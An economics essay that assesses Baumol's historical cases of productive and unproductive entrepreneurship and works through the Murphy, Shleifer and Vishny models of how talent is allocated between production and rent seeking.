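In the early Middle Ages, land and castles were the most coveted forms of wealth, and people usually gained more of them by fighting. English law gave a father's whole estate to the eldest son, so younger sons who did not enter the church often had no respectable career except fighting. William Marshal, the fourth son of a minor noble, became one of the richest men in England this way. Military men also adopted new technology, including the stirrup, which made cavalry far more effective. They replaced square wooden castles with round stone towers, which had no corners for attackers to dig under and bring down.

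Baumol connected this warfare with slow growth between the death of Charlemagne in 814 and the end of the tenth century, but his examples come from later. William the Conqueror, whose followers hoped for English land, invaded in 1066, and Marshal made his career in the second half of the twelfth century. By then, on Baumol's own account, the rules had changed and water mills were common in France and southern England. The examples show that fighting was profitable and that ambitious men fought, but not that fighting held back growth in the earlier period. They also suggest that war and mill-building could flourish together.

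Baumol thought the rules had changed by the end of the eleventh century. The church had begun to impose truces on the barons, and governments later enforced peace more effectively. Towns won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and runaway serfs became free after living in a town for a year and a day. Cistercian monks took over existing mills, improved them and built many more. Donors gave the order few large gifts but often exempted it from road and river tolls and from the tithe, a church tax on produce, so it kept more of the return on each new investment. Early in the fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris, not counting floating mills. Medieval mills also sawed timber, pounded cloth and worked the bellows of blast furnaces.

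This is the best of Baumol's European cases, because historians can document the exemptions and the towns' privileges without looking at how people responded to them. But the mills were not purely productive. After building one, the Cistercians would sue to stop their neighbours from grinding with animals, and Baumol granted that mill owners may have wanted the monopoly more than the efficiency. The owners of two dams on the same river sued each other from the late thirteenth century until the early fifteenth, when one could no longer pay the court fees.

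The monks' motives are also unclear. Historians told Baumol they had no ready explanation for the order's enterprise. One suggestion is that monks wanted less manual labour so that they could spend more time on their religious duties. If so, part of the demand for mills came from a goal unrelated to wealth, power or prestige, even though the exemptions made mills more profitable.

Baumol argued that Europe turned back to war in the fourteenth century. Armies acquired cannon and heavier armour, and inventors designed a war wagon driven by a windmill. Mercenary companies sold their services to whichever side offered the best terms and lived at the public's expense between contracts. Baumol wrote that payoffs "must have tilted" towards military inventions, but he gave no figures for those payoffs. He inferred them from the behaviour, so the case cannot test whether behaviour follows payoffs.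 He also listed other possible causes of the economic decline, including plague, a colder climate and a church that had begun to suppress new ideas.

### Examinations and iron in China

Imperial China gave its greatest rewards to men who passed a series of state examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the government held them every three years, and only a few hundred candidates passed each time. Those who passed could enter the bureaucracy, which gave them a higher social rank than any merchant could reach. Their official salaries were low, so many recovered the cost of their education from the people they governed. Rich merchants often spent their money preparing their descendants for the examinations. Building up a visible business was also risky, because the emperor could confiscate it and officials might take it over.

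Baumol acknowledged that Song China was prosperous and inventive. It had gunpowder, paper, waterwheels, elaborate water clocks and perhaps the compass. But he followed historians who thought these inventions had not made industry flourish, and he linked this failure to rules that favoured officials over entrepreneurs.

Other historians see much more growth. Hartwell (1966), in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise*, judged that China's economy changed between about 750 and 1100 in ways roughly comparable to Europe's from the Crusades to the eve of the French Revolution. He pointed to the spread of money, new credit institutions, wider trade and the settlement of marginal land. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a teaching resource from Columbia University, puts iron output at around 125,000 tons in 1078, six times the output in 800. Wood for fuel grew scarce, and Wagner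 (2003), in *10–14th Century Chinese Blast Furnaces*, reports that industries, including iron, turned to coal.

The figure of 125,000 tons for 1078 is an extrapolation from the roughly 3,300 tonnes of iron that officials recorded receiving that year. It depends on the assumption, among others, that these receipts were a 10 percent tax on only one of several parts of the industry. Another reconstruction gives 75,000 tons, and some scholars doubt that there was a Song boom at all. Output in later centuries is also very uncertain. But the case for a large industry doesn't rest on one year's tax receipts. Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, writes that China's iron industry was the largest and most efficient in the world around 1600, and had been for 2,000 years.

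The timing is awkward for Baumol's argument. The examinations began in 605 and stayed small for more than three centuries, until the Song government expanded them. Iron output apparently peaked for the period around the time of this expansion. If rewards for scholarship deprive industry of talent, we would expect industry to suffer as more people gain access to those rewards.

A defender of Baumol could reply that the army bought a great deal of iron, so state demand could have driven the industry whatever happened to entrepreneurs. The examinations also became the main route into government only under the Ming and Qing dynasties, after 1368, and may have done most of their damage then. Huang (2023), in *The Exam that Broke Society*, argues that they channelled the country's best talent into the service of the state. And Song industry might have grown faster without the examinations. The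 Song evidence shows that industry could thrive alongside them, but not how much harm they did. To find that out, we need to know what people did when the examinations stopped.

### The abolition of the examinations

In January 1904 the Qing court approved a plan to phase out the examinations, and in September 1905 it abolished them at every level from the following year. This quickly removed a very large reward. Late in the nineteenth century the gentry, the class that people joined by passing the lowest examination, made up about 2 percent of the population and received about 24 percent of national income. Officials, who had usually passed at least two levels, averaged about 5,000 taels of silver a year including unofficial income, while an unskilled labourer in Beijing earned about 33.

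The abolition applied everywhere, so no region that kept the examinations was available for comparison. Bai (2019), in *Farewell to Confucianism*, instead used the quotas that limited how many candidates could pass in each prefecture, an administrative district below the province. The government had set most of these quotas by 1724 and changed them little afterwards. They ranged from about 9 places per million people to about 1,700. Where places were plentiful, candidates had a better chance of passing, so the examinations should have kept more people away from other careers. Abolition should therefore have released more talent in those prefectures than in others.

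Bai measured what people turned to by counting new mechanized private firms and new students from each prefecture at Japanese technical academies and universities. Bai's working paper covers 262 prefectures, home to about 90 percent of the population, and estimates the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = *β*(*Post*ₜ × ln *q*ᵢ) + *λ*ᵢ + *η*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of new firms or students per million people in prefecture *i* in year *t*, and *q*ᵢ is the prefecture's quota per million people. *Post*ₜ equals 1 after the abolition and 0 before it. *λ*ᵢ accounts for fixed differences between prefectures, *η*ₜ for whatever affected the whole country in a given year, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the remaining error. The coefficient *β* measures how much more high-quota prefectures changed than low-quota ones.

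Bai estimates that, after the abolition, a prefecture of average population gained 0.23 more new firms and 0.66 more students a year than one with about half as many places per head. Between the prefectures with the highest and lowest quotas, the difference is 1.6 firms and five students a year. The relationship between quotas and modern activity showed no trend before the abolition and jumped immediately after it. It remained when Bai allowed the effects of coastal location, population, city size and the presence of foreign firms to change at the abolition too.

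Quotas might still be correlated with something else that became more valuable after 1904, such as political connections, so Bai used an old tax threshold. The Ming dynasty had classed prefectures as important if they owed more than 150,000 stones (a Chinese unit of measure) of agricultural tax. The early Qing government kept the distinction and gave these prefectures larger quotas. In 1731 it adopted a different ranking but left the quotas unchanged. Prefectures just above and just below the threshold should therefore have been similar by 1904 in most respects except their quotas. Those above it had a larger rise in new firms and students, although only 72 prefectures were reasonably close to the threshold.

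Bai also found signs that the quality of the students changed. Before the abolition, those who went to Japan took an average of 4.69 years to gain admission to a school there, and afterwards they took 2.46. The fall was steeper for students from high-quota prefectures, which suggests that more capable people had begun to go. Part of the overall fall may not be real, if the school records stop too early to include recent arrivals who were slow to get in, but that would less easily explain the difference between prefectures.

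Bai's results do not fully match Bai's model. The model implies that high-quota prefectures should have had fewer modern firms and students than others before the abolition, and that the gap should have closed afterwards. In the data, there was almost no gap before the abolition, and high-quota prefectures pulled ahead afterwards. Perhaps they had advantages, such as more educated families, that the incentive to prepare for the examinations had offset. Modern firms were also so rare before 1904 that a shortfall would have been hard to detect. Either explanation would reconcile the model with the data, but neither is part of the model.

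The students are weaker evidence than the firms, because some young men may have gone to Japan to pursue the same official careers by a new route, while someone who raised capital and installed a steam engine had more clearly changed occupation. *The longer abolition of the Chinese imperial examination system* describes how the old examination titles, which the government used as an incentive for modern schooling, were not substantially reformed until the revolution of 1911.

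The comparison also cannot show how much the examinations had harmed China as a whole. It measures differences between prefectures, so it misses any effect that the abolition had equally everywhere. It also covers a period when Chinese entrepreneurs could buy foreign machinery, which nobody could do under the Song. And studying for the examinations was not necessarily a waste. HKU Business School's *Beyond the Butterfly Effect* reports on work by Ting Chen, James Kung and Chicheng Ma, who found that a place's past success in the examinations has a measurable effect on its economic development today. If families kept up a habit of schooling after the examinations were abolished, some of the effort they had put into winning official posts later became useful.

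### Which propositions the cases support

All of these cases except the fourteenth century include independent evidence that the rules differed. They vary much more in how strongly they support the claims that people responded to the difference and that an economy became more or less innovative as a result.

| | Did effort follow the rewards? | Did innovation follow? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rome** | Partly: the upper classes avoided trade, but freedmen took it up | Doubtful, since Romans spread many new techniques |
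| **Early medieval barons** | Yes | Not shown, because the examples are later than the slow growth |
| **Medieval towns and abbeys** | Probably, though religious aims may have contributed | Plausibly, with some monopoly mixed in |
| **Fourteenth century** | Not a test, because Baumol inferred the rewards | Impossible to separate from plague and other causes |
| **Song China** | Probably | No: industry grew as the examinations expanded |
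| **Abolition of the examinations** | Yes, and this is the strongest evidence | Only in part: more firms adopted machinery |

The abolition is the strongest support for Baumol's claim that effort follows rewards. The court removed a reward by decree, and within a few years people were founding more firms in the prefectures that had lost more of it. A sudden change in what people wanted is unlikely to explain this, because the change would have had to be larger in places that an old tax rule had favoured.

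Rome and Song China, the two cases that seemed to show the greatest waste, no longer support Baumol's claim about innovation. The medieval mills still do, but to make them stronger evidence, a historian would have to show that places which granted tolls, tithes and town privileges on better terms built more mills than similar places which did not. Bai could make that kind of comparison for China because the Qing government recorded a quota for every prefecture.

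## The Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny model of talent

After the Qing court abolished the imperial examinations, the number of new firms increased most in the prefectures that had offered the most examination places per head. Government and business had apparently been competing for some of the same people. Baumol did not explain this competition, because he expected new rules to favor people with different talents. Murphy and colleagues explained it with a model in which the same ability is useful in both careers.

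Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny accepted that some gifts suit only one occupation. A great singer or basketball player earns far more by singing or playing than by doing anything else. Other people are unusually intelligent or energetic, and could come near the top as entrepreneurs, officials, lawyers, speculators or clerics. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier worked mainly as a tax collector. Talleyrand was a bishop with a large tax income, and showed a great talent for business when he escaped to the United States after the French Revolution. For people like these, the choice of career depends on where it pays most to be a little better than everyone else.

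### Returns to ability

An activity's returns to ability are how fast earnings in it rise with ability. They depend partly on how widely a person can apply their talent. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, but an inventor can put one good idea into every unit of a product. Returns also depend on the size of the market. An all-round athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player in the world than the best volleyball player, because far more people pay to watch tennis.

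In the model, a person of ability *A* who runs a firm earns a profit of

*y* = *sAF*(*H*) − *wH*.

Here *s* is the state of technology, which all firms share, *H* is the total ability of the firm's workers, and *w* is the wage per unit of ability. *F*(*H*) is the firm's output before it is multiplied by technology and the entrepreneur's ability. *F* has diminishing returns, so each addition to *H* adds less output than the one before. The good sells at a price of 1. Murphy and colleagues built on the model in Lucas's *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), in which people differ in managerial talent and divide into managers and employees.

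Suppose *s* and *w* are both 1 and *F*(*H*) is √*H*. An entrepreneur of ability 4 does best with a workforce of 4. Output is 4 × 2 = 8 and wages are 4, so the profit is 4. An entrepreneur of ability 8 with the same workforce would produce 16 and still pay 4 in wages, for a profit of 12. Doubling ability triples the profit because it doubles revenue but leaves costs unchanged. The abler entrepreneur does best with a larger workforce of 16. Output is then 32 and wages are 16, so the profit is 16, four times what the entrepreneur of ability 4 earns.

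Anyone can instead work for a wage of *wA*, which rises only in proportion to ability, *A*. When *w* is 1, a person of ability 4 earns 4 whether they run a firm or work for one, so people above that level run firms and people below it work for them. The wage adjusts until firms want to hire as much labour as workers offer. If there are too many workers, the wage falls and the most able of them start firms.

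The size of the reward for ability depends on how quickly returns to scale diminish. If *F*(*H*) = *H*^α, with α between 0 and 1, then raising the workforce by 1 percent raises output by about α percent. Economists call α the elasticity of output with respect to labour. The entrepreneur hires until one more unit of labour adds just enough output to pay its wage:

α*sAH*^(α−1) = *w*, so *H* = (α*sA*/*w*)^(1/(1−α)).

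Wages then take a share α of output, which leaves a profit of (1 − α)*sAH*^α. Substituting for *H* makes the maximized profit proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)), so it rises with the square of ability when α is 1/2 and with the cube when α is 2/3. Doubling a person's ability multiplies their earnings by four in the first case and by eight in the second.

The activity where earnings rise more steeply with ability may pay most people less. Suppose earnings rise with the square of ability in one activity and with the cube in another. A person of ability 1 would earn 48 in the first and 30 in the second, while a person of ability 2 would earn 192 and 240. The two activities pay the same at an ability of 1.6, and everyone above that level earns more in the second. If production and rent seeking both reward ability steeply, the most able people go wherever the reward is steepest, regardless of the effect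 on society.

### How the ablest entrepreneur sets the rate of growth

So far the model explains who runs firms. To connect this with growth, Murphy and colleagues assumed that everyone learns the best firm's methods after one period:

*s*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − 1) × (ability of the ablest entrepreneur at *t* − 1).

In Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model, ability ranges from 1 to a maximum *a*, and each person lives for one period. If the most able person has an ability of 2 and runs a firm, technology doubles every period. If a period is a thirty-year generation, technology grows by about 2.3 percent a year.

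In a one-sector economy, growth is as fast as it can be, even though the most able entrepreneur earns nothing from the gains that later generations get by copying. Such unrewarded gains would usually be a reason to expect too little innovation, but here the most able person runs a firm anyway, and the model leaves out how hard entrepreneurs choose to work.

That stops being true once there is a second productive sector, even if nobody seeks rents. Suppose people spend half of their income on each of two goods, and production has an elasticity of 2/3 in one sector and 1/2 in the other. Everyone above some level of ability, say 1.6, runs a firm in the sector with the higher elasticity. Technology improves by a factor of 2 each period in that sector, but by a factor of only 1.6 in the other. Real wages grow by a factor of about 1.79, the geometric mean of the two.

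Society would do better if the second most able person moved to the other sector, where they would raise the growth factor from 1.6 to nearly 2. In the crowded sector they add nothing to growth, because someone more able already determines its rate, but they stay because the pay is higher. Murphy and colleagues considered the objection that able people innovate faster when they work near each other. They saw no reason to think that this effect is strongest in the sector that pays talent best, or that it requires so many people in one place. Private returns can therefore draw talent to the wrong sector even when both sectors are productive.

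### Adding rent seekers

Murphy and colleagues then returned to a single productive sector and let rent seekers take a share *T* of its profits through bribes, taxes, fees and other costs of doing business. If all entrepreneurs together earn *Y*, the rent seekers divide *TY* among themselves. A rent seeker of ability *A* who employs a staff of size *H* earns

*R* = *TY* × *AG*(*H*) / (the sum of *AG*(*H*) over all rent seekers) − *wH*.

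The function *G* plays the same role in rent seeking as *F* does in production. Rent seekers compete for a fixed pot, and each gets a share in proportion to ability and the scale of the operation. An able official or litigator takes more with the same staff, and also gains more from a bigger one. Entrepreneurs choose the same workforce as before, since the workforce that maximizes profit also maximizes 80 percent of it.

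Suppose that the elasticity is 1/2 in production and 2/3 in rent seeking, and that *T* is 20 percent. Let profits before the rent seekers' cut be 60*A*², so that entrepreneurs keep 48*A*². Let rent seekers earn 30*A*³ and workers 54*A*.

| Ability | Working for a wage | Running a firm | Seeking rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **54** | 48 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 81 | **108** | 101 |
| 2 | 108 | 192 | **240** |

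People with an ability below about 1.1 become workers, those between 1.1 and 1.6 run firms, and those above 1.6 seek rents. The best entrepreneur now has an ability of 1.6, so technology grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation instead of doubling. After three generations it is 4.1 times its starting level, compared with 8 times if the ablest person had run a firm, and the gap keeps widening.

Murphy and colleagues identified three distortions in this case:

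1. Rent seekers hire people who would otherwise have helped to produce goods.
2. The least able entrepreneurs close their firms and work for wages.
3. The ablest people become rent seekers, which leaves less able people to improve technology.

Losing workers and weak entrepreneurs lowers the level of income. Losing the ablest people also lowers its rate of growth.

Now suppose the elasticity is 2/3 in production and 1/2 in rent seeking. Entrepreneurs keep 30*A*³ and rent seekers earn 48*A*². Everyone with ability above 1.6 runs a firm, the next group down seeks rents, and the least able are workers. Rent seeking makes the economy poorer because rent seekers hire workers away from production and because some people who could have run firms take income from other people's firms instead. But the person of ability 2 is still an entrepreneur, so technology still doubles every generation. If rent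 seeking lowers income by a tenth, the country will stay a tenth below its potential without falling further behind.

### The marginal person and the ablest person

In the model, a larger *T* pushes people into rent seeking if their ability is near the level at which running a firm and seeking rents pay equally. It does not push the ablest people into it. Suppose *T* rises from 20 to 30 percent where rent seeking has the higher elasticity. Entrepreneurs now keep 42*A*² instead of 48*A*². If wages and the earnings of rent seekers stay the same, the level of ability at which the two careers pay equally falls from 1.6 to 1.4. A person of ability 1.5 used to earn 108 by running a firm and could have made 101 by seeking rents. Running a firm now pays only 94.5, so this person switches. A person of ability 2 was already a rent seeker and remains one.

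Growth still falls, because the best entrepreneur now has an ability of 1.4 instead of 1.6. Here the ablest person still running a firm is also the one close to indifferent between the two careers, so the growth rate depends on people near the margin. Cutting *T* has the opposite effect. Some of the weaker rent seekers go into business, where they are abler than anyone already there, so a single reform raises the growth rate permanently.

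Where production has the higher elasticity, people at the margin matter much less. If profits before the cut are 37.5*A*³ and *T* rises from 20 to 30 percent, entrepreneurs keep 26.25*A*³. The ability at which people are indifferent between running a firm and seeking rents rises from 1.6 to about 1.83. People between those levels leave business, so income falls. Growth does not fall, because the person of ability 2 still earns more by running a firm (210) than by seeking rents (192).

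The most able people are the last to switch because they gain the most from their current occupation. In the original example with *T* at 20 percent, seeking rents pays a person of ability 1.7 about 6 percent more than running a firm, and a person of ability 2 25 percent more. If the other payoffs were fixed, a big enough change in *T* would make even the most able switch, but in the full model those payoffs adjust and prevent it. When rent seeking has the higher elasticity, it still attracts the most able even if *T* is small, because few people seek rents and each gets a large share of the pot. When production has the higher elasticity, the most able stay in business even if *T* is large, because the pot shrinks as entrepreneurs leave.

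A government can therefore raise growth even if none of the most brilliant rent seekers switch to production. To make them switch, it would have to change how steeply rewards rise with ability in rent seeking compared with production. A cap on damages might do this, because a brilliant litigator could then win little more than a competent one. The policies that Baumol discussed mostly change how much an activity pays. In the model, it also matters how much more the activity pays the best people than the merely good ones.

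However, the result about *T* depends on free entry. Murphy and colleagues also described two sectors with the same production function but different prices, each with a fixed number of firms. The ablest people outbid everyone else for places in the higher-priced sector, and the owners of those places collect part of the gain. They suggested this may be why finance attracted abler people in the 1980s. But many official careers also have a fixed number of places, as the Chinese bureaucracy did. If a larger *T* makes each post more valuable and the government creates no new ones, the ablest people may well leave business for office. So the claim that *T* moves only marginal people fits litigation or lobbying, which newcomers can enter freely, better than government posts.

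### Why rent seeking so often pays better

Murphy and colleagues thought that in most countries and periods talented people have chosen rent seeking, and that entrepreneurship has been a fairly rare exception. They grouped the causes under three headings:

| | Favours rent seeking | Favours entrepreneurship |
|---|---|---|
| **Market size** | The government, army or church controls large resources; unclear property rights leave a lot of wealth open to capture | Large markets for goods; good transport and communications |
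| **Firm size** | Officials and soldiers have wide discretion, and neither law nor custom limits what they collect | Easy entry and expansion; slowly diminishing returns; access to capital |
| **Contracts** | Rent seekers keep much of what they capture; employers can see and reward individual results | Clear property rights and patents; protection from expropriation; freedom to start a firm |

This list is broader than the formal model. With free entry, the most able person's choice of occupation depends only on the relative elasticities, so market size can affect that choice only in a version like the one with fixed places. Murphy and colleagues relied on argument and examples for the rest of the list.

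On market size, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argue that rent seekers compete for a country's existing wealth, while an innovator usually wins part of one market for a limited time. A rich country with slow growth is therefore especially attractive to rent seekers, because it has a lot of wealth to take and weak demand for new products, which people mostly buy as their incomes rise. In 1990 Murphy and colleagues gave the United States and Argentina as examples.

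Governments also limit the size of firms, for instance by licensing industrial capacity. This hurts the best entrepreneurs most, because they gain most from expanding. Officials may impose these limits to collect bribes.

If the most able people always went where they could run the largest firms, those firms would have the most able heads. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny called this prediction patently false and concluded that contracts, which determine the share of the gains a person can keep, probably matter at least as much as scale. The early car industry attracted enormous talent, perhaps because able people could start their own companies. In a mature manufacturer, an inventor works in a team, and it's hard to tell who contributed what. Lawyers and speculators can more easily show what they have won. Some officials keep almost everything they take. In India, people paid hundreds of thousands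 of dollars for jobs that let them charge farmers for water that was supposed to be free.

Only relative rewards matter for this choice. Murphy and colleagues suggested that Japanese manufacturing might attract inventors without rewarding them especially well, because law and government pay talent even worse there.

### Measuring returns to ability in finance

The model is of little use for studying a real economy unless someone can measure how steeply rewards rise with ability in different careers. Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, did this for engineers in France. French engineering schools admit students by their rank in a national competitive exam, so a school's selectivity is a reasonable measure of its graduates' talent. Célérier and Vallée sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity and compared graduates' pay in surveys between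 1983 and 2011.

Moving up one group raised pay by 6.5 percent in finance and by 2 percent elsewhere. If each of the nine steps is worth the same, then in finance graduates of the top school earn at least 75 percent more than those of the bottom group, compared with about 20 percent more in other industries. Engineers in finance earned 25 percent more than other engineers on average. When Célérier and Vallée let the return to talent differ by industry, this premium fell to 2.4 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

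Their explanation, which resembles the headings in the table above, is that banks can easily observe what a trader has earned, rivals can hire the trader away, and one person can manage a lot of money. They cite an estimate that capital per employee at the top American securities firms rose from $124,000 in 1972 to $1,789,000 in 2004, in constant dollars. In the published version, Célérier and Vallee (2019) also found that the size of a worker's projects rises more with talent in finance than in other industries, which is the mechanism in the model.

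Steep returns to talent in finance do not prove that the industry has drawn talent away from other work. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, examined Swedish test scores and school results and found that the talent entering finance did not improve as pay there surged, either on average or at the top. Changes in workers' talent, or in what it earned, could not explain the surge either. This conflicts with the French result, perhaps because the countries or the measures of talent differ. Finance is also an imperfect example of rent seeking, and Célérier and Vallée left open whether the industry takes a rent from the rest of the economy. They measured the private return to ability, which is what the model uses to predict careers.

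### A single scale of ability

Murphy and colleagues rank everyone's talent on one scale, so the best rent seeker would also have been the best entrepreneur. If a brilliant litigator would have made a mediocre engineer, society loses much less than the model implies when she goes into law. *Careers in Finance* finds that people starting their careers treat finance and high tech as substitutes, which offers some support for the idea that industries draw on a common pool. But two industries can share many recruits even if the best people in one would not be the best in the other.

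Economists also use Roy models, in which a person can be good at one occupation and bad at another. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019) applies one to the United States between 1960 and 2010, when the occupations of different groups of Americans became more alike. Better allocation of talent explains between 20 and 40 percent of growth in market output per person in that period. Misplaced talent can therefore greatly reduce output even when ability does not fall on a single scale. The loss comes from people working in occupations that do not suit them, and it can occur without any rent seeking.

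The model also leaves out what people like doing. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) studies the question Murphy and colleagues raised, using data on students at two highly selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire. At identical wages, students near one end of the range preferred a public-sector job to a private one by an amount worth about 60 percent of the average public wage they expected. Students near the other end preferred the private job by about 69 percent of that wage. With tastes this varied, some of the most able people will turn down the career that pays them best.

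A tax on all high earners can change which careers people choose if they also value the work itself. If careers differ only in pay, taxing them all at the same rate leaves their ranking unchanged. But suppose law pays 200, science pays 120, and a certain scientist values her enjoyment of science at 50. Without a tax, law is worth 200 to her and science 170. A 50 percent tax on both salaries reduces law to 100 and science to 110, because it does not touch her enjoyment of the work. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) built their analysis on this effect in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*. They found that using general income tax to redirect talent brings small gains, and that taxes and subsidies for particular professions would achieve far more.

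### Growth that depends on one person

By tying technology to the most able entrepreneur alone, the model exaggerates the difference between losing weaker entrepreneurs to rent seeking and losing the strongest. Suppose that five entrepreneurs contribute 50, 25, 12, 8 and 5 units of innovation. Innovation falls by 13 percent if the two weakest become rent seekers, and by 75 percent if the two strongest do. Rent seeking that attracts only weaker entrepreneurs would then slow growth a little, whereas in the model it lowers only the level of income, but it would still do much more harm if it attracted the strongest.

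The assumption also implies that discrimination can raise growth. Suppose the ablest people can earn the most from rent seeking, and the dominant group bars an ethnic minority from the army and the government. The minority's ablest members then have to do other work, and some start firms. If the range of ability is the same in both groups, the best entrepreneur is now as able as anyone in the country, and growth returns to its maximum. Murphy and colleagues thought this might partly explain why majorities shut Jews in Europe, the Chinese in Malaysia, and Indians and Lebanese in Africa out of many such positions, since the dominant group keeps more of the rents and has a richer economy to take them from. Excluded minorities plausibly supplied many entrepreneurs, but in the model even a tiny minority would undo all the harm that rent seeking does to growth, which is hard to believe.

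*Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) uses a more realistic rule. In its model, every innovator adds to growth, but ability is so unevenly distributed that a few people produce most of the innovation. The alternative to innovating is to work for a wage. Low and moderate taxes on profits barely affect growth because they push out the weakest innovators, who contribute little. Only very high taxes drive out the most able innovators.

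*T* is also a tax on profits, yet Murphy and colleagues found that even a modest rise in it can lower growth. The main difference is what entrepreneurs can do instead. Wage work rewards ability less steeply than innovation does, so the least able entrepreneurs are the first to leave for it. If the alternative is a kind of rent seeking that rewards ability more steeply than innovation, the most able leave first. A tax that does little harm in a country where failed entrepreneurs take ordinary jobs could therefore do a lot of harm where successful ones can become powerful officials.

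Neither model includes technology from abroad. A small country whose ablest people are all in government can still import machines that foreign entrepreneurs invented. It may fall behind in adopting them, but its growth will not depend only on the ability of its own best entrepreneur.

### The size of *T*

Murphy and colleagues treat *T* as fixed from outside the model, although they note that it might depend on a country's income or the stability of its government. With *T* fixed, rent seekers as a group take the same share of profits regardless of their number or ability. An extra rent seeker therefore gains at the expense of other rent seekers and takes nothing more from entrepreneurs. The damage comes from losing the productive work that rent seekers and their staff would otherwise do. Murphy and colleagues also write that talented recruits improve rent seeking and so raise the burden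 on producers, but their equations leave out this effect.

Acemoglu (1995) modeled this in *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*. An entrepreneur's chance of meeting a rent seeker equals the proportion of rent seekers in the population. If each rent seeker demands half of the entrepreneur's output, entrepreneurs lose an average of 5 percent of their output when a tenth of the population seeks rents, and 20 percent when two-fifths do. People's career choices therefore affect the payoffs on which those choices depend. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny also studied this feedback in 1993. But everyone in Acemoglu's main model has the same ability, so it cannot show which career attracts the most able people.

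Even a well-meaning government may be unable to bring *T* down to zero. In *Property Rights, Corruption, and the Allocation of Talent*, Acemoglu and Verdier start from the fact that investors need officials to enforce their property rights, which gives those officials a chance to take bribes. In their model, the best feasible arrangement includes some corruption, some rents for government employees and some misallocation of talent, so a country with a little of each is not necessarily badly run.

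### Rent seeking with no useful output

Rent seekers in the model produce nothing, although most real occupations mix rent seeking with useful work. This assumption does not affect the model's prediction about careers, which depends only on private returns, but it does increase the calculated loss to society. If a lawyer who earns 240 also gives other people benefits worth 100, for instance by making contracts more reliable, the loss from her not running a firm is 100 smaller.

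Estimates of such effects are shaky. Lockwood and colleagues drew on studies suggesting that high-paying professions tend to harm other people and low-paying ones tend to benefit them, but warned in their 2015 working paper that the results depend crucially on these estimates. Kleven (2025), in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, also stressed how uncertain the existing estimates are, but found a net benefit using evidence on top entrepreneurs who moved abroad. The estimate implies that a 10 percent rise in top earners' earnings raises everyone else's by about 1.1 percent. Since it comes from entrepreneurs, it is compatible with the view that other highly paid people, such as some lawyers and traders, do society more harm than good.

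## Why rent seeking can sustain itself

In the 1991 model, rent seekers together take a fixed share of profits. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) lets the burden on producers grow with the number of rent seekers. It concludes that rent seeking may become more attractive relative to production as more people do it. If so, two countries with the same laws, technology and people could end up with very different incomes.

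### Increasing returns to rent seeking

Most activities pay less as more people take them up. Murphy and colleagues gave three reasons why rent seeking might be different. First, the main cost may come at the start. Once a country has a legal code that lets people sue each other for large sums, each further lawsuit is cheap. Second, rent seeking creates demand for defence, since a firm facing lawsuits has to hire its own lawyers. Third, each rent seeker is less likely to be caught when there are more of them. If the police can solve 100 thefts a year, a thief's chance of being caught is one in two when there are 200 thefts and one in ten when there are 1,000.

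The argument from defence is the least certain of the three, because defences such as good locks also make burglary less rewarding. Defence helps rent seeking spread mainly where the defenders can also attack, as lawyers and armed guards can.

### A farm economy with two outcomes

Murphy and colleagues made their case with a model of a simple farm economy. The version below uses illustrative numbers, and its result holds even without the three effects above.

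A farmer can grow a crop worth 10 that raiders can steal, or a subsistence crop worth 4 that they can't. Anyone can give up farming to become a raider, and a raider can take at most 6. Let *r* be the number of raiders for each farmer who grows the exposed crop. When *r* is below 1, each raider takes the full 6 and the average farmer keeps 10 − 6*r*. When *r* reaches 1, the farmer keeps 4, and raiders can't take more because farmers would switch to the subsistence crop. When *r* is above 1, the raiders share the 6 they can take from each farmer, so each raider gets 6/*r*.

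| Raiders per farmer | A farmer earns | A raider earns | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 (for the first raider) | Nobody |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | Raiders take up farming |
| 0.67 | 6 | 6 | Nobody, but any disturbance grows |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 6 | Farmers take up raiding |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | Farmers take up raiding |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | Nobody |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Raiders take up farming |

If there are fewer than about 0.67 raiders per farmer, raiding dies out and everyone earns 10. If there are more, people keep moving into raiding until there are 1.5 raiders per farmer, or 60 percent of the population. Everyone then earns 4, the same as if nobody had discovered the better crop. Raiding uses up the whole gain, just as competition for import licences did in Krueger's model.

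As raiding spreads, a raider's income stays at 6 and then falls. A farmer's income falls sooner, so raiding becomes more attractive relative to farming, which is enough to produce two stable outcomes.

Two outcomes are possible only if the most a raider can take is between 4 and 10. If it were 3, nobody would raid, because even the subsistence crop yields more. If it were 12, the first raider would do better than any farmer, and the good outcome could not last. A country full of raiders might therefore be stuck in the worse of two possible outcomes, or its property rights might be so weak that no other outcome is possible.

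An observer who sees only the raiders cannot tell whether a country is in a trap or has hopelessly weak property rights, but what happens after a temporary shock can show which it is. If a foreign army drives out most of the raiders and then leaves, a country that was in a trap stays peaceful, while the other kind fills up with raiders again. Such evidence is hard to find, and Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, in *Poverty Traps*, describe traps of all kinds as among the most influential yet elusive ideas in economics.

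### Why small reforms fail

Suppose better courts reduce the most a raider can take from 6 to 5. In the trap, this changes nothing, because raiders are so numerous that each already takes only 4. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the bad equilibrium "will not be affected by minor improvements of property rights". To end it, the courts would have to lower the limit below 4, so that even the subsistence crop yielded more than raiding.

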